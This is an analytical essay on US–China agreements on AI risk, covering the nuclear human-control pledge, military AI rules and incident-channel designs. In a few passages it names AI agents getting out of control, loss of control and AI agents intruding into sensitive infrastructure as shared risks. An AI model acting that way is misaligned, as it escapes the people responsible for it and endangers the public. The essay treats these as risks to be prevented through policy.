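# Near-Term US–China Agreements on AI Risk: The Proposals and Their Feasibility

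## What have the United States and China already agreed on AI risk?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments have begun to discuss its dangers while competing over it. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP article in The Straits Times, lists shared risks including the hacking of infrastructure, help for people who want to build biological weapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that get out of control. Analysts in both countries have proposed modest steps against such risks, including a wider pledge of human control over weapons, a line for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents, exchanges on how to test models, and joint statements on biological weapons and on loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of the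 people responsible for it and they cannot readily restore that control.

The two governments took up several of these ideas in 2026. By late November they had announced an AI dialogue, agreed in principle to set up an incident channel and, according to the United States, agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. Nearly all of this is based on separate statements by each side, and some of it on one official's television interviews.

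### Why "near-term" leaves out treaties and inspections

A near-term step is a measure the two governments could adopt within about two years on executive authority, without a treaty or inspections.

Treaties take longer because legislators have to approve them. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must consent, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. Negotiators would also have to agree on what the treaty covers, and the two governments have not published an agreed definition of even an "AI incident".

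Inspections would be difficult because foreign officials would need to enter the data centres where companies train and run their models, or examine records of that work, and either would expose commercial and military secrets. AI models are also harder to count than missiles, because a model is a set of files that an engineer can copy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". President Donald Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

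A president can act quickly on his own, but he can also reverse those actions without anyone's approval. The two-year window from late 2026 closes only weeks before Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor would soon inherit any step taken in that window, and no law would require the successor to keep it.

### The forms an understanding can take

Governments can record an understanding in several ways short of a treaty, most of which are not binding under international law. These differ in how precisely each side commits itself in public and how awkward it would be for either to back out.

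A joint statement is a single text that both governments approve word for word and publish. Neither can later dispute the wording, but no court could enforce it. With separate readouts, each government writes its own summary of a meeting, chooses what to omit, and answers only for its own version. A point made in both readouts amounts to parallel declarations, while a point made in only one is not a public concession by the other government. The fact sheet that the White House issued in September 2026 is a readout written as a list of outcomes.

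A memorandum of understanding is a signed document, often between ministries and often not legally binding. It is useful mainly for procedure, since it can set out which offices are in charge, which events call for a message and how quickly the other side should reply. The American and Chinese defence ministries signed two in 2014, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on conduct when their ships and aircraft meet. A working-level arrangement between officials may be little more than a list of contacts and a schedule of meetings. Officials can set one up without ceremony and let it lapse without outsiders noticing.

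For the AI measures now under discussion, working-level arrangements may matter more than leaders' statements. Two leaders can endorse an incident channel in a sentence, but nobody can operate it until officials have written down who answers at each end.

### The official record

| Date | Occasion | Announcement on AI | Who announced it | Joint text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet in Lima | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | No; separate readouts |
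| 14 May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Talks on AI "guardrails"; a planned protocol on best practices | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in an interview | None known |
| 20 September 2026 (reported on 21 September) | Economic and trade talks in New York | The two teams also discussed AI | Xinhua, China's state news agency | None known |
| 24–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | An AI dialogue, with its next exchange in or by November; agreement to set up an incident channel | Both governments | No; two closely matching texts |
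| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control; Bessent reports an understanding on military AI | Xinhua; Bessent, in an interview the next day | None known |

The May entry is the least documented. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), a Reuters report, said the delegations would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder's source was Bessent, who also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading the race. Neither government mentioned such a protocol in its September sentences on AI. Bessent mentioned "best practices" again in November, but this time for testing models.

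The Chinese side published almost nothing about the New York talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but gives it only one sentence, at the end, after describing the trade consultations that Vice-Premier He Lifeng held with Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The American side disclosed a little more. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used that weekend's meetings to work on creating the channel. So senior officials had discussed the idea in at least one round of talks before the presidents endorsed it.

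### The two texts of September 2026

The Washington summit produced the most definite commitments so far. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet released late on Friday 25 September, has three sentences on the new arrangements. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes them in full. China's State Council published its own English version on Saturday, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two side by side.

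They match almost word for word. Both governments describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and both agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Officials probably negotiated one English text, which each government then adjusted. The adjustments are small:

- Washington wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue. Beijing wrote that they agreed on its establishment, which leaves open whether anything yet existed.
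- The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", Beijing "in November 2026". A meeting in October would have satisfied the American sentence and missed the Chinese one. A meeting in November satisfies the Chinese sentence and, on an ordinary reading, the American one too.
- The White House called the subject "super intelligence", or SI, and Beijing called it AI. The dialogue therefore has two names, the US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and the China–US AI Dialogue.

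Both governments also wrote of the "next" exchange, so both counted an earlier meeting, presumably the New York talks, as part of the series. This fits Xi's remark that the two sides can "continue" their AI dialogue, reported in Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the Chinese readout of the White House talks.

The difference over names is mostly a matter of taste for now. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because, he says, it makes intelligence sound fake, and his officials use "super intelligence" (SI) as a synonym for AI. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Beijing's text shows no sign of that. Xinhua seems to have found a compromise since. In its September readout, Trump speaks of artificial intelligence, while in its November readout he speaks of super intelligence (超级智能) and Xi still says artificial intelligence (人工智能). The choice of term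 could start to matter once somebody drafts a definition. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in almost every field, and under that definition an "SI incident" would exclude most of the thefts, malfunctions and intrusions that a channel might be for.

Neither government said more about how the arrangements would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what notice each side would give. The trade outcomes of the same summit were far more specific. Washington and Beijing agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, China planned to buy at least 10 million metric tons of coal in both 2027 and 2028, and Xi spoke of a new "joint arrangement" between the trade teams. For AI, the two governments gave only a month and named no office. They also agreed to speed up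 work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts there credited the summit with working groups that might keep disputes from escalating, but saw no major breakthrough.

The two presidents' remarks that week differed. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, speaking at the White House, called for AI development to always remain under human control.

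### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York, eight days before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit opened in Shenzhen. He was addressing the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes ties between the two countries. He has told a congressional committee that he is the person who "manages the relationship with China on AI", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The Treasury released his remarks as prepared for delivery. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises them, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes them at greater length.

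Bessent gave the dialogue two aims: to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He went beyond the September texts, which had promised an exchange of views, by saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also described the channel as a way for either country to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had set a threshold for seriousness in September.

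These additions deserve some caution because they are one government's expectations, set out before the meeting, and Xinhua's later readout from Shenzhen includes nothing equivalent to the exchange on testing. Bessent told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide. He presented the AI dialogue, alongside the new boards for trade and investment, as another way of managing the relationship.

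### Shenzhen, and what remains unconfirmed

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the readout Xinhua issued that day, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Trump names super intelligence, along with agriculture and energy, as a field for more cooperation. Both passages report what one president told the other. The paragraph on what the two sides agreed contains only one new item, an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and does not mention AI. The Chinese readout therefore reports no joint commitment on AI.

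The American version claims more, and Trump gave it over several statements. He told the broadcaster NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits, but when asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He told Fox News that the two would work together on reasonable rules, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that they were going to do "some joint guardrails". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by KJZZ, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply.

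Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with it but does not confirm it.

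That leaves the two promises from September, and no source confirms that the governments have kept either one.

It is unknown whether the dialogue met separately from the presidents in November. The Korea Times had read the White House's wording about a November exchange as a reference to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, and that may be all that took place. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer, who had discussed AI in New York, all attended that meeting, according to UDN's attendance list. They could have held a separate session on AI in the same two days, but 杨 and 王 mention none, and neither do VOA or NPR in their reports after the summit.

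The channel is in a similar state. On 10 November Bessent was still describing an agreement to establish one, and AFP described the upcoming Shenzhen meeting as an attempt to bring the idea "closer to fruition". Neither Xinhua's readout nor the American accounts of the meeting say that the channel has opened, which offices would staff it or whether anyone has tested it. It is safer to assume that it exists only as an agreement in principle until one of the governments says it has opened. Reuters expected the two presidents to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

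## Can the pledge of human control over nuclear weapons be extended?

The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen covers military decisions in general, but neither government has published it. The firmest commitment on military AI that both have put in writing covers only nuclear weapons. It is one sentence, now known as the human-control principle, from Biden's meeting with Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024.

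### The words of November 2024

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Beijing's main readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), describes the need in the same words but says the presidents "stressed" it.

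The sentence does not mention AI and is connected to it only by the sentences around it. On its own, it would apply just as well to a simple automatic trigger. This is an advantage because the two governments did not have to define AI first. The word "maintain" implies that humans already had control in both countries, so neither side admitted to needing a change. Affirming a "need" is also weaker than promising that one's government will or will not do something.

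The American readout also has a looser sentence, which says the leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout omits this sentence. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson's account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes it in nearly the same terms, but was posted about three and a half hours after the main readout, according to the ministry's time stamps. So Beijing accepted the sentence but gave it less prominence.

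Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement on nuclear decisions, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. The sentences on AI that the two governments published in September 2026 do not repeat the principle.

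### Where the decision sits in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the chain of people, sensors, computers and radio links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and carry out the response. The decision to use a weapon is one part of this chain. A missile warning would pass through it roughly as follows.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Does the 2024 wording apply? |
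|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines; radars track objects in flight | Find faint signals and discard clutter | No |
| Early warning | Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack, and how large | Classify a launch, count missiles, predict targets | No |
| Data fusion | Staff combine the warning with other intelligence | Merge everything into one picture with a confidence score | No |
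| Advice to the leader | Advisers set out the options and the time left | Rank the options, forecast the enemy's reply | No |
| Decision | The leader orders a launch or declines to | Take the decision itself | Yes |
| Transmission | Officers authenticate the order and send it to the crews | Route the order around damaged links | Only if a machine could issue an order that no human gave |
| Delivery systems | Crews launch; missiles and aircraft carry the warheads | Navigate, recognise targets, steer a crewless carrier | To an unordered launch; probably not to guidance afterwards |

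Qi Haotian of Peking University describes the same gap in an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He argues that AI at the strategic level is embedded at many points in a system of people and machines, and is not simply a matter of "controlling the button". A leader with sole control of the button may still depend on software for almost everything he knows when he presses it. He also has little time to check that information, because a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and warning, assessment and advice use up part of that.

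The wording also leaves open when the human has to decide. A leader could order a machine in peacetime to retaliate if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital, so a human would have made the decision, but perhaps years before the launch. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final choice. The United States and China have not published a view on whether a fully automatic version would count as human control.

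### Extensions within the nuclear field

The easiest extension would be for Trump and Xi to repeat the pledge in their own names. This wouldn't change how either country operates its nuclear forces, but officials in Washington could work from a commitment made by their own president, which matters in an administration with little attachment to Biden's diplomacy. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University advises the two sides to build on military principles they already share before they attempt substantive military talks. He thinks Trump's wish to look like a peace president creates an opening.

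Neither military would have much reason to resist a reaffirmation, so it is a little odd that there has not been one. A closely related subject came up in November, when Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met and agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, KJZZ reported. The next obvious occasion for a reaffirmation is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The pledge would be stronger if the United States and China agreed on what "human control" means. Even sympathetic experts paraphrase the 2024 sentence in different ways. Sun describes a consensus that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", which would cover storage, movement and guidance as well as the decision to fire. A useful definition would probably say that a person with legal authority must give the order during the crisis itself, that this person must be able to reject a machine's advice, and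 that silence never counts as consent. Neither country could then build a system that retaliates automatically, or one that launches unless somebody stops it in time.

The militaries would start to object here, because each keeps secret what happens if an attack kills its country's leader. An enemy who knew the procedure could plan around it. American officers would be wary of any text that narrowed the president's options, and Chinese officers would be wary of any discussion of who besides Xi can authorise a launch. The two sides could avoid both problems by defining what the human in control must be able to do without saying who that person is. Experts have already done some work on vocabulary in unofficial talks. Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds on AI and international security since 2019, and the results include three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues.

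#### Early warning and advice

Extending the pledge to early warning and decision support would close the largest gap shown in the table. The United States, Britain and France made this broader pledge in 2022, committing to keep humans involved in actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that execute it. In practice, a trained officer would have to examine the sensor data behind any machine-generated warning, and the alert level could not rise on the software's assessment alone. Advisers would also have to tell the leader which parts of a briefing came from a model.

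Sun considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and wants both sides to weigh the benefits too. That seems right, since software that recognises a weather satellite's launch or notices a faulty radar could prevent a false alarm. He proposes that the two countries break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps, identify the risks at each, and look for red lines that both could accept. They could do much of this by discussing an imaginary country's systems, without revealing how their own work.

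Both militaries would resist mainly because every extra check uses up minutes. American war plans have long included the option of launching silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. China has fewer weapons, has a policy of never using them first, and traditionally planned to absorb a strike and then retaliate, which should make delay easier to accept. But the Pentagon's annual reports describe a Chinese effort to build the satellites and radars needed to launch on warning. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, also told VOA that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries.

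Qi adds that the weaker side may feel this pressure more, because AI could help the stronger side find mobile missiles and other hidden forces. If the weaker side then doubts that its weapons would survive a first strike, it may feel it has to use them early or lose them. A pledge about warning software would not remove that fear. This is partly why Qi also wants a mutual promise of no first use, which the United States has never accepted.

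#### Cyber operations against nuclear command

Each government could also promise not to use AI-enabled cyber operations to interfere with the other's nuclear command. Military hackers would have to leave nuclear command networks off their target lists, and officers who send AI agents to explore foreign systems would need some way to keep the agents out of those networks. The promise is meant to prevent a misreading, because officers who find an intruder in a warning network may think he is preparing to blind it when he only wants to spy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, warns that governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque.

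A pledge against cyber operations on nuclear command should probably not be limited to "AI-enabled" ones. The victim of an intrusion often cannot tell whether AI was used, and the danger is the same either way. A pledge covering all such operations would be simpler.

The intelligence services would resist strongly because they want to know whether the other side is preparing to launch, and access to its networks is one way to find out. Commanders would object because some satellites and communication links carry both nuclear and conventional traffic, so a promise to spare them would also protect part of the enemy's conventional command in a war. Neither side would hand over a list of its nuclear networks, because an attacker could use it.

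The two governments also disagree about whether China is already carrying out cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. In Lima, Biden raised "deep concerns" about such attacks, according to the White House, while Xi said there was no evidence for such claims and that China opposes all cyberattacks, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Beijing could sign a non-interference pledge without changing its public position, so many in Washington would give it little credit.

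### Conventional forces and the November 2026 understanding

Sun would extend the pledge beyond nuclear weapons only to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential", and would have unofficial experts discuss the scope first. Anti-satellite weapons and long-range conventional missiles that can reach nuclear bases might qualify. The understanding Bessent reported in November 2026 is, on its face, far wider.

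Bessent worded it in more than one way in his CNBC interview of 20 November, which Reuters quoted in a report carried by AsiaOne. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

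These are three different rules. The first covers military decisions of any size, but only those "that SI makes". Read literally, it does not cover a general who makes his own decision on a model's advice. The second leaves out small actions, and the third leaves out everything after the launch. News agencies added their own versions. Reuters began its report by referring to military decisions that "use" AI, a much larger class than decisions AI makes, while the Bloomberg story in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, opened with the narrower ban on autonomous major actions.

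It is unclear from Trump's own remarks which version he accepted. He promised "joint guardrails" in the future tense and did not mention weapons. He had told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), a phrase that sounds more like civilian rules. The Epoch Times, which ran Frudd's article, asked the White House for more on the agreement but had no answer by publication.

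Xi's line in Shenzhen, that AI should always remain under human control, is more general. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports it without mentioning military decisions or any agreement from Trump. Xi had said the same at the September summit, where it made the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). This is his standing position on AI as a whole, so Chinese officials could keep repeating it without confirming what Bessent said.

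#### What "involved" and "major" would require

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained what counts as "major" or how much human participation is enough. Whether the understanding would restrict anyone depends on both.

A serious rule on human control would have to specify at least who approves what, how long they have and what they can see. A human is involved in launching an operation even if a commander approves an air campaign on Monday and lets software choose and strike targets until Friday. A human is also involved if an officer has ten seconds to approve each strike from a computer's list, or if she watches a screen and can call off an attack. But only an officer with time to examine the target, and with information that does not all come from the same software, exercises much judgment.

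The word "major" is also a problem. If it refers to size, the rule omits the small incidents most likely to start a crisis between the two countries, such as a drone firing on a ship in the South China Sea. The negotiators could define "major" by target instead, so that no machine may attack the other country's territory, crewed ships and aircraft, or satellites without a human order for that attack. Patrol commanders could apply that rule because they know what they are aiming at, even when they cannot foresee the consequences.

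Any such rule would have to exempt some automatic weapons. Navies already have defensive guns that can fire without a new human command, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. Bessent's first wording, applied literally, would forbid these guns from firing this way, and neither the US nor the Chinese navy would agree to switch them off.

The American military's domestic rule on human control is flexible. Under Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Much of the human involvement can therefore come years before a battle. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand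 the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American forces, but Congress has passed neither.

The PLA would object for similar reasons. Its modernisation programme includes spreading AI through the armed forces, which Chinese leaders call "intelligentization", and Qi writes that neither side is willing to appear weak in military AI. Both militaries could probably accept the loosest reading of Bessent's words. A rule requiring human approval of each attack would hamper them much more, above all in a war over Taiwan, where both expect to use large numbers of drones and jamming may cut the drones off from their operators.

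### A false warning, traced through two versions of the pledge

Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. One could be modeled on a false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. He reached that judgment partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

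Suppose a similar reflection sets off an alarm during a naval standoff near Taiwan, and the country receiving the alarm now uses AI to do the work Petrov did. The times are invented but plausible.

1. **Minute 1.** The software classifies the bright patches as six missile launches and displays 96 per cent confidence.
2. **Minute 3.** A second program merges the warning with other intelligence. It treats the standoff at sea as a sign of attack and raises the confidence. It also receives the first program's result by two routes and counts it twice.
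3. **Minute 5.** Advisers brief the leader from a screen that shows expected losses and ranks the possible responses. Nobody in the room has seen the satellite images.
4. **Minute 9.** The leader orders a launch. Officers check the codes and the crews obey.

Nobody has broken the 2024 pledge, because a human had and exercised control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording would not have helped either, since a human was plainly involved and the machine was not autonomous.

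The pledge could be extended with a clause on early warning. No AI assessment could raise the nuclear alert level, or go to the leader as a warning of attack, until a trained officer had examined the sensor data and a different kind of sensor had confirmed it. In one hypothetical case, an AI system mistakenly reports a missile attack. At minute 2, the officer sees patches of light that do not move as rockets do, so she marks the alarm as unconfirmed and the alert level does not change. Ground radars, which would normally detect real warheads about ten to fifteen minutes into their flight, find nothing. By minute 16 the alarm is over, and the leader hears of it as a software fault.

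The clause would leave a leader less time to decide. Had the missiles in Petrov's case been real, the leader would have lost about a third of the flight time or more, and against a missile from a nearby submarine he might have lost all of it. Governments that plan to launch on warning will not accept that easily. The clause also depends on the officer being willing to doubt the software. Petrov had reasons to distrust a new satellite system, but his successor may have watched the software give the right answer every day for years. Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations, and an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen would satisfy the clause without making anyone safer. So the two militaries would also need to train officers to disagree with the software, and to test whether they do.

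### The objection that the pledge changes nothing

In 2024, neither country was known to be planning to let a computer start a nuclear war. A critic can therefore say that Biden and Xi promised to continue what they were already doing, and the word "maintain" largely supports that reading. The United States gave up nothing, because it had already made the broader pledge with Britain and France. Neither side could inspect the other's command system to check that it was keeping the promise.

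China's reluctance to agree to the statement is weak evidence that it had military content. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024), Beijing agreed only after months of reported resistance, which seems strange if the words were empty. But Chinese officials may have disliked adopting American wording, or wanted something in return, such as progress on no first use.

A better reply is that the pledge could restrain future decisions. Governments find it easiest to rule out a weapon before anyone has built it, and pressure for speed will grow as AI improves and missiles get faster. If a general in either country later proposes automatic retaliation, opponents can point to a statement by their own head of state. A determined leader could still overrule that statement, but would have to do so knowingly. This argument is stronger for China, where Xi made the statement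 himself, than for the United States, where Trump can treat it as Biden's. A reaffirmation would therefore be worth having, even though it would change no one's behaviour at first.

The objection is weakest against a clause on early warning and advice. Practice in these areas is still changing, so a rule adopted in the next year or two could affect how engineers design the systems and how officers learn to use them.

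## How would a channel for AI incidents work?

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in principle to set up in September 2026 is for the hours and days after an AI incident, when one government may have to work out whether the other is attacking it. The Straits Times quotes a 15 November article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in which Christopher LaRoche wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". He called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

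Neither government has published a design. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, the Brazilian magazine Veja expected the two sides to settle the details within days (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions were who would be at each end of the channel and whether the text defines an incident. His examples of possible incidents were a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash. Each would call for a different message to different people.

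### Why the existing lines are not enough

The United States and China already have several channels for crisis communication. In 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, and announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. In 2008 they agreed on a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, according to War on the Rocks. The model for such links was the line Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly diplomatic messages travelled. Soviet diplomats in Washington had been sending theirs by telegraph runner, according to a 2024 article in Lawfare. The article made an early case for an "AI hotline" or, failing that, an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents over existing lines.

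The existing lines are slow and their operators know little about AI, though using them would be cheaper. A caller has to give 48 hours' notice to use the Defense Telephone Link, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations released in 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. The people who answer may also be unable to judge a report. If a caller says that thieves have copied a model's weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), someone at the other end has to know what the thieves can now do.

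China has also often declined to talk. Karson and Koh note that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the Defense Telephone Link unused, without formally suspending it, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

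A new line would not fix this by itself. A commentary against adding another hotline, published by the Honolulu research institute Pacific Forum (2022), warned of "false hope" and argued that Beijing sees such lines as tools for manipulation. It advised Washington to change its expectations and work on how its own agencies would coordinate in a crisis. After the balloon dispute, Chen (2023) wrote in *A Crisis in Communication* that Beijing consistently refuses American calls during crises, and that the two sides need basic trust before a hotline can help.

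The record is discouraging, but it consists mostly of telephone calls made during public disputes. A Chinese official who answered the phone in 2001 would have had to say something before the leadership had settled its position. A written notice is much easier to handle, because the official can log it, pass it to a specialist and reply the next day. Even if he never replies, his government has the information. Silence from Beijing would therefore pose little risk if Washington were using the channel to warn it about a runaway American system. If Washington needed an answer, it would face roughly the same problem as in 2001, and American officials should plan for that.

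The usual model for written notices is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. The American and Russian centres keep a secure line open around the clock and send each other short messages in fixed formats, mostly notifications under arms control agreements. Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, believes a similar arrangement for AI would at least force both states to think through technical and organisational questions (Al-Sayed 2026, in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*). But in nuclear notifications, governments report on their own missiles, whereas AI incidents begin inside companies. Some of the recent intrusions came to light only because the companies reported themselves.

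### The two IAPS designs

IAPS has published two designs for US–China communication on AI incidents. The first is a set of provisional recommendations signed by Karson Elmgren, and the second is *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren.

Karson and Koh propose a voluntary notification channel that would carry only factual, technical information and involve no enforceable commitments. Civilian agencies would run it. On the American side, these might be the State Department and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and on the Chinese side, the foreign ministry and the internet regulator. Officials would use the channel to report misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. They would raise clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels, and would not use this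 one to assign blame or trade intelligence.

A three-tier framework would govern when the two sides use the channel and how it operates in each case. Karson and Koh base it on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of leading AI developers, draws between three activities:

- **Information sharing** is informal and continuous, and the participants decide together what is useful.
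- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to a government authority after a specific event that meets set criteria. It usually goes one way and is often compulsory.
- **Incident response** begins as soon as somebody has identified an incident. Messages go in several directions between the developer's own teams and those affected.

Between two governments, this suggests routine exchanges at the bottom tier, formal notices at the middle tier, and ongoing contact between technical staff during an incident at the top tier. Karson and Koh use the word "notification" instead of the Forum's "reporting" because no one would be obliged to send anything.

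Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID), that would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, establish notification procedures, and consult after an incident to review what happened. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, some of them military. The structure comes from the MMCA. Existing defence channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone flying where it should not.

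The two designs differ mainly in how much must be set up before the first message. Karson and Koh's plan could begin with two offices, a template and a list of contacts. AIRID needs meetings, members and a phased start, but it also lets the two sides argue about definitions, something a duty officer handling an urgent message can't do. The designs are reasonably compatible, and Karson and Koh would accept a channel either within the governments' AI dialogue or beside it. It is probably sensible to open the channel with a rough definition, then use the dialogue to improve it by going over real cases.

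The MMCA is a mixed precedent because its talks survived a suspension but were unavailable for more than two years. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks met all three conditions, yet China suspended them in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The working group had last met in December 2021, and VOV World reported that it resumed meeting in Honolulu in 2024. The South China Morning Post described a later round in Qingdao with officers from several services of each country.

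#### Civilian or military

Karson and Koh want civilians to run the channel because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts first. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He worries that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the affected government might have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the interference. Al-Sayed describes a similar danger and adds that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review left open using nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear strategic attacks, which may include cyberattacks.

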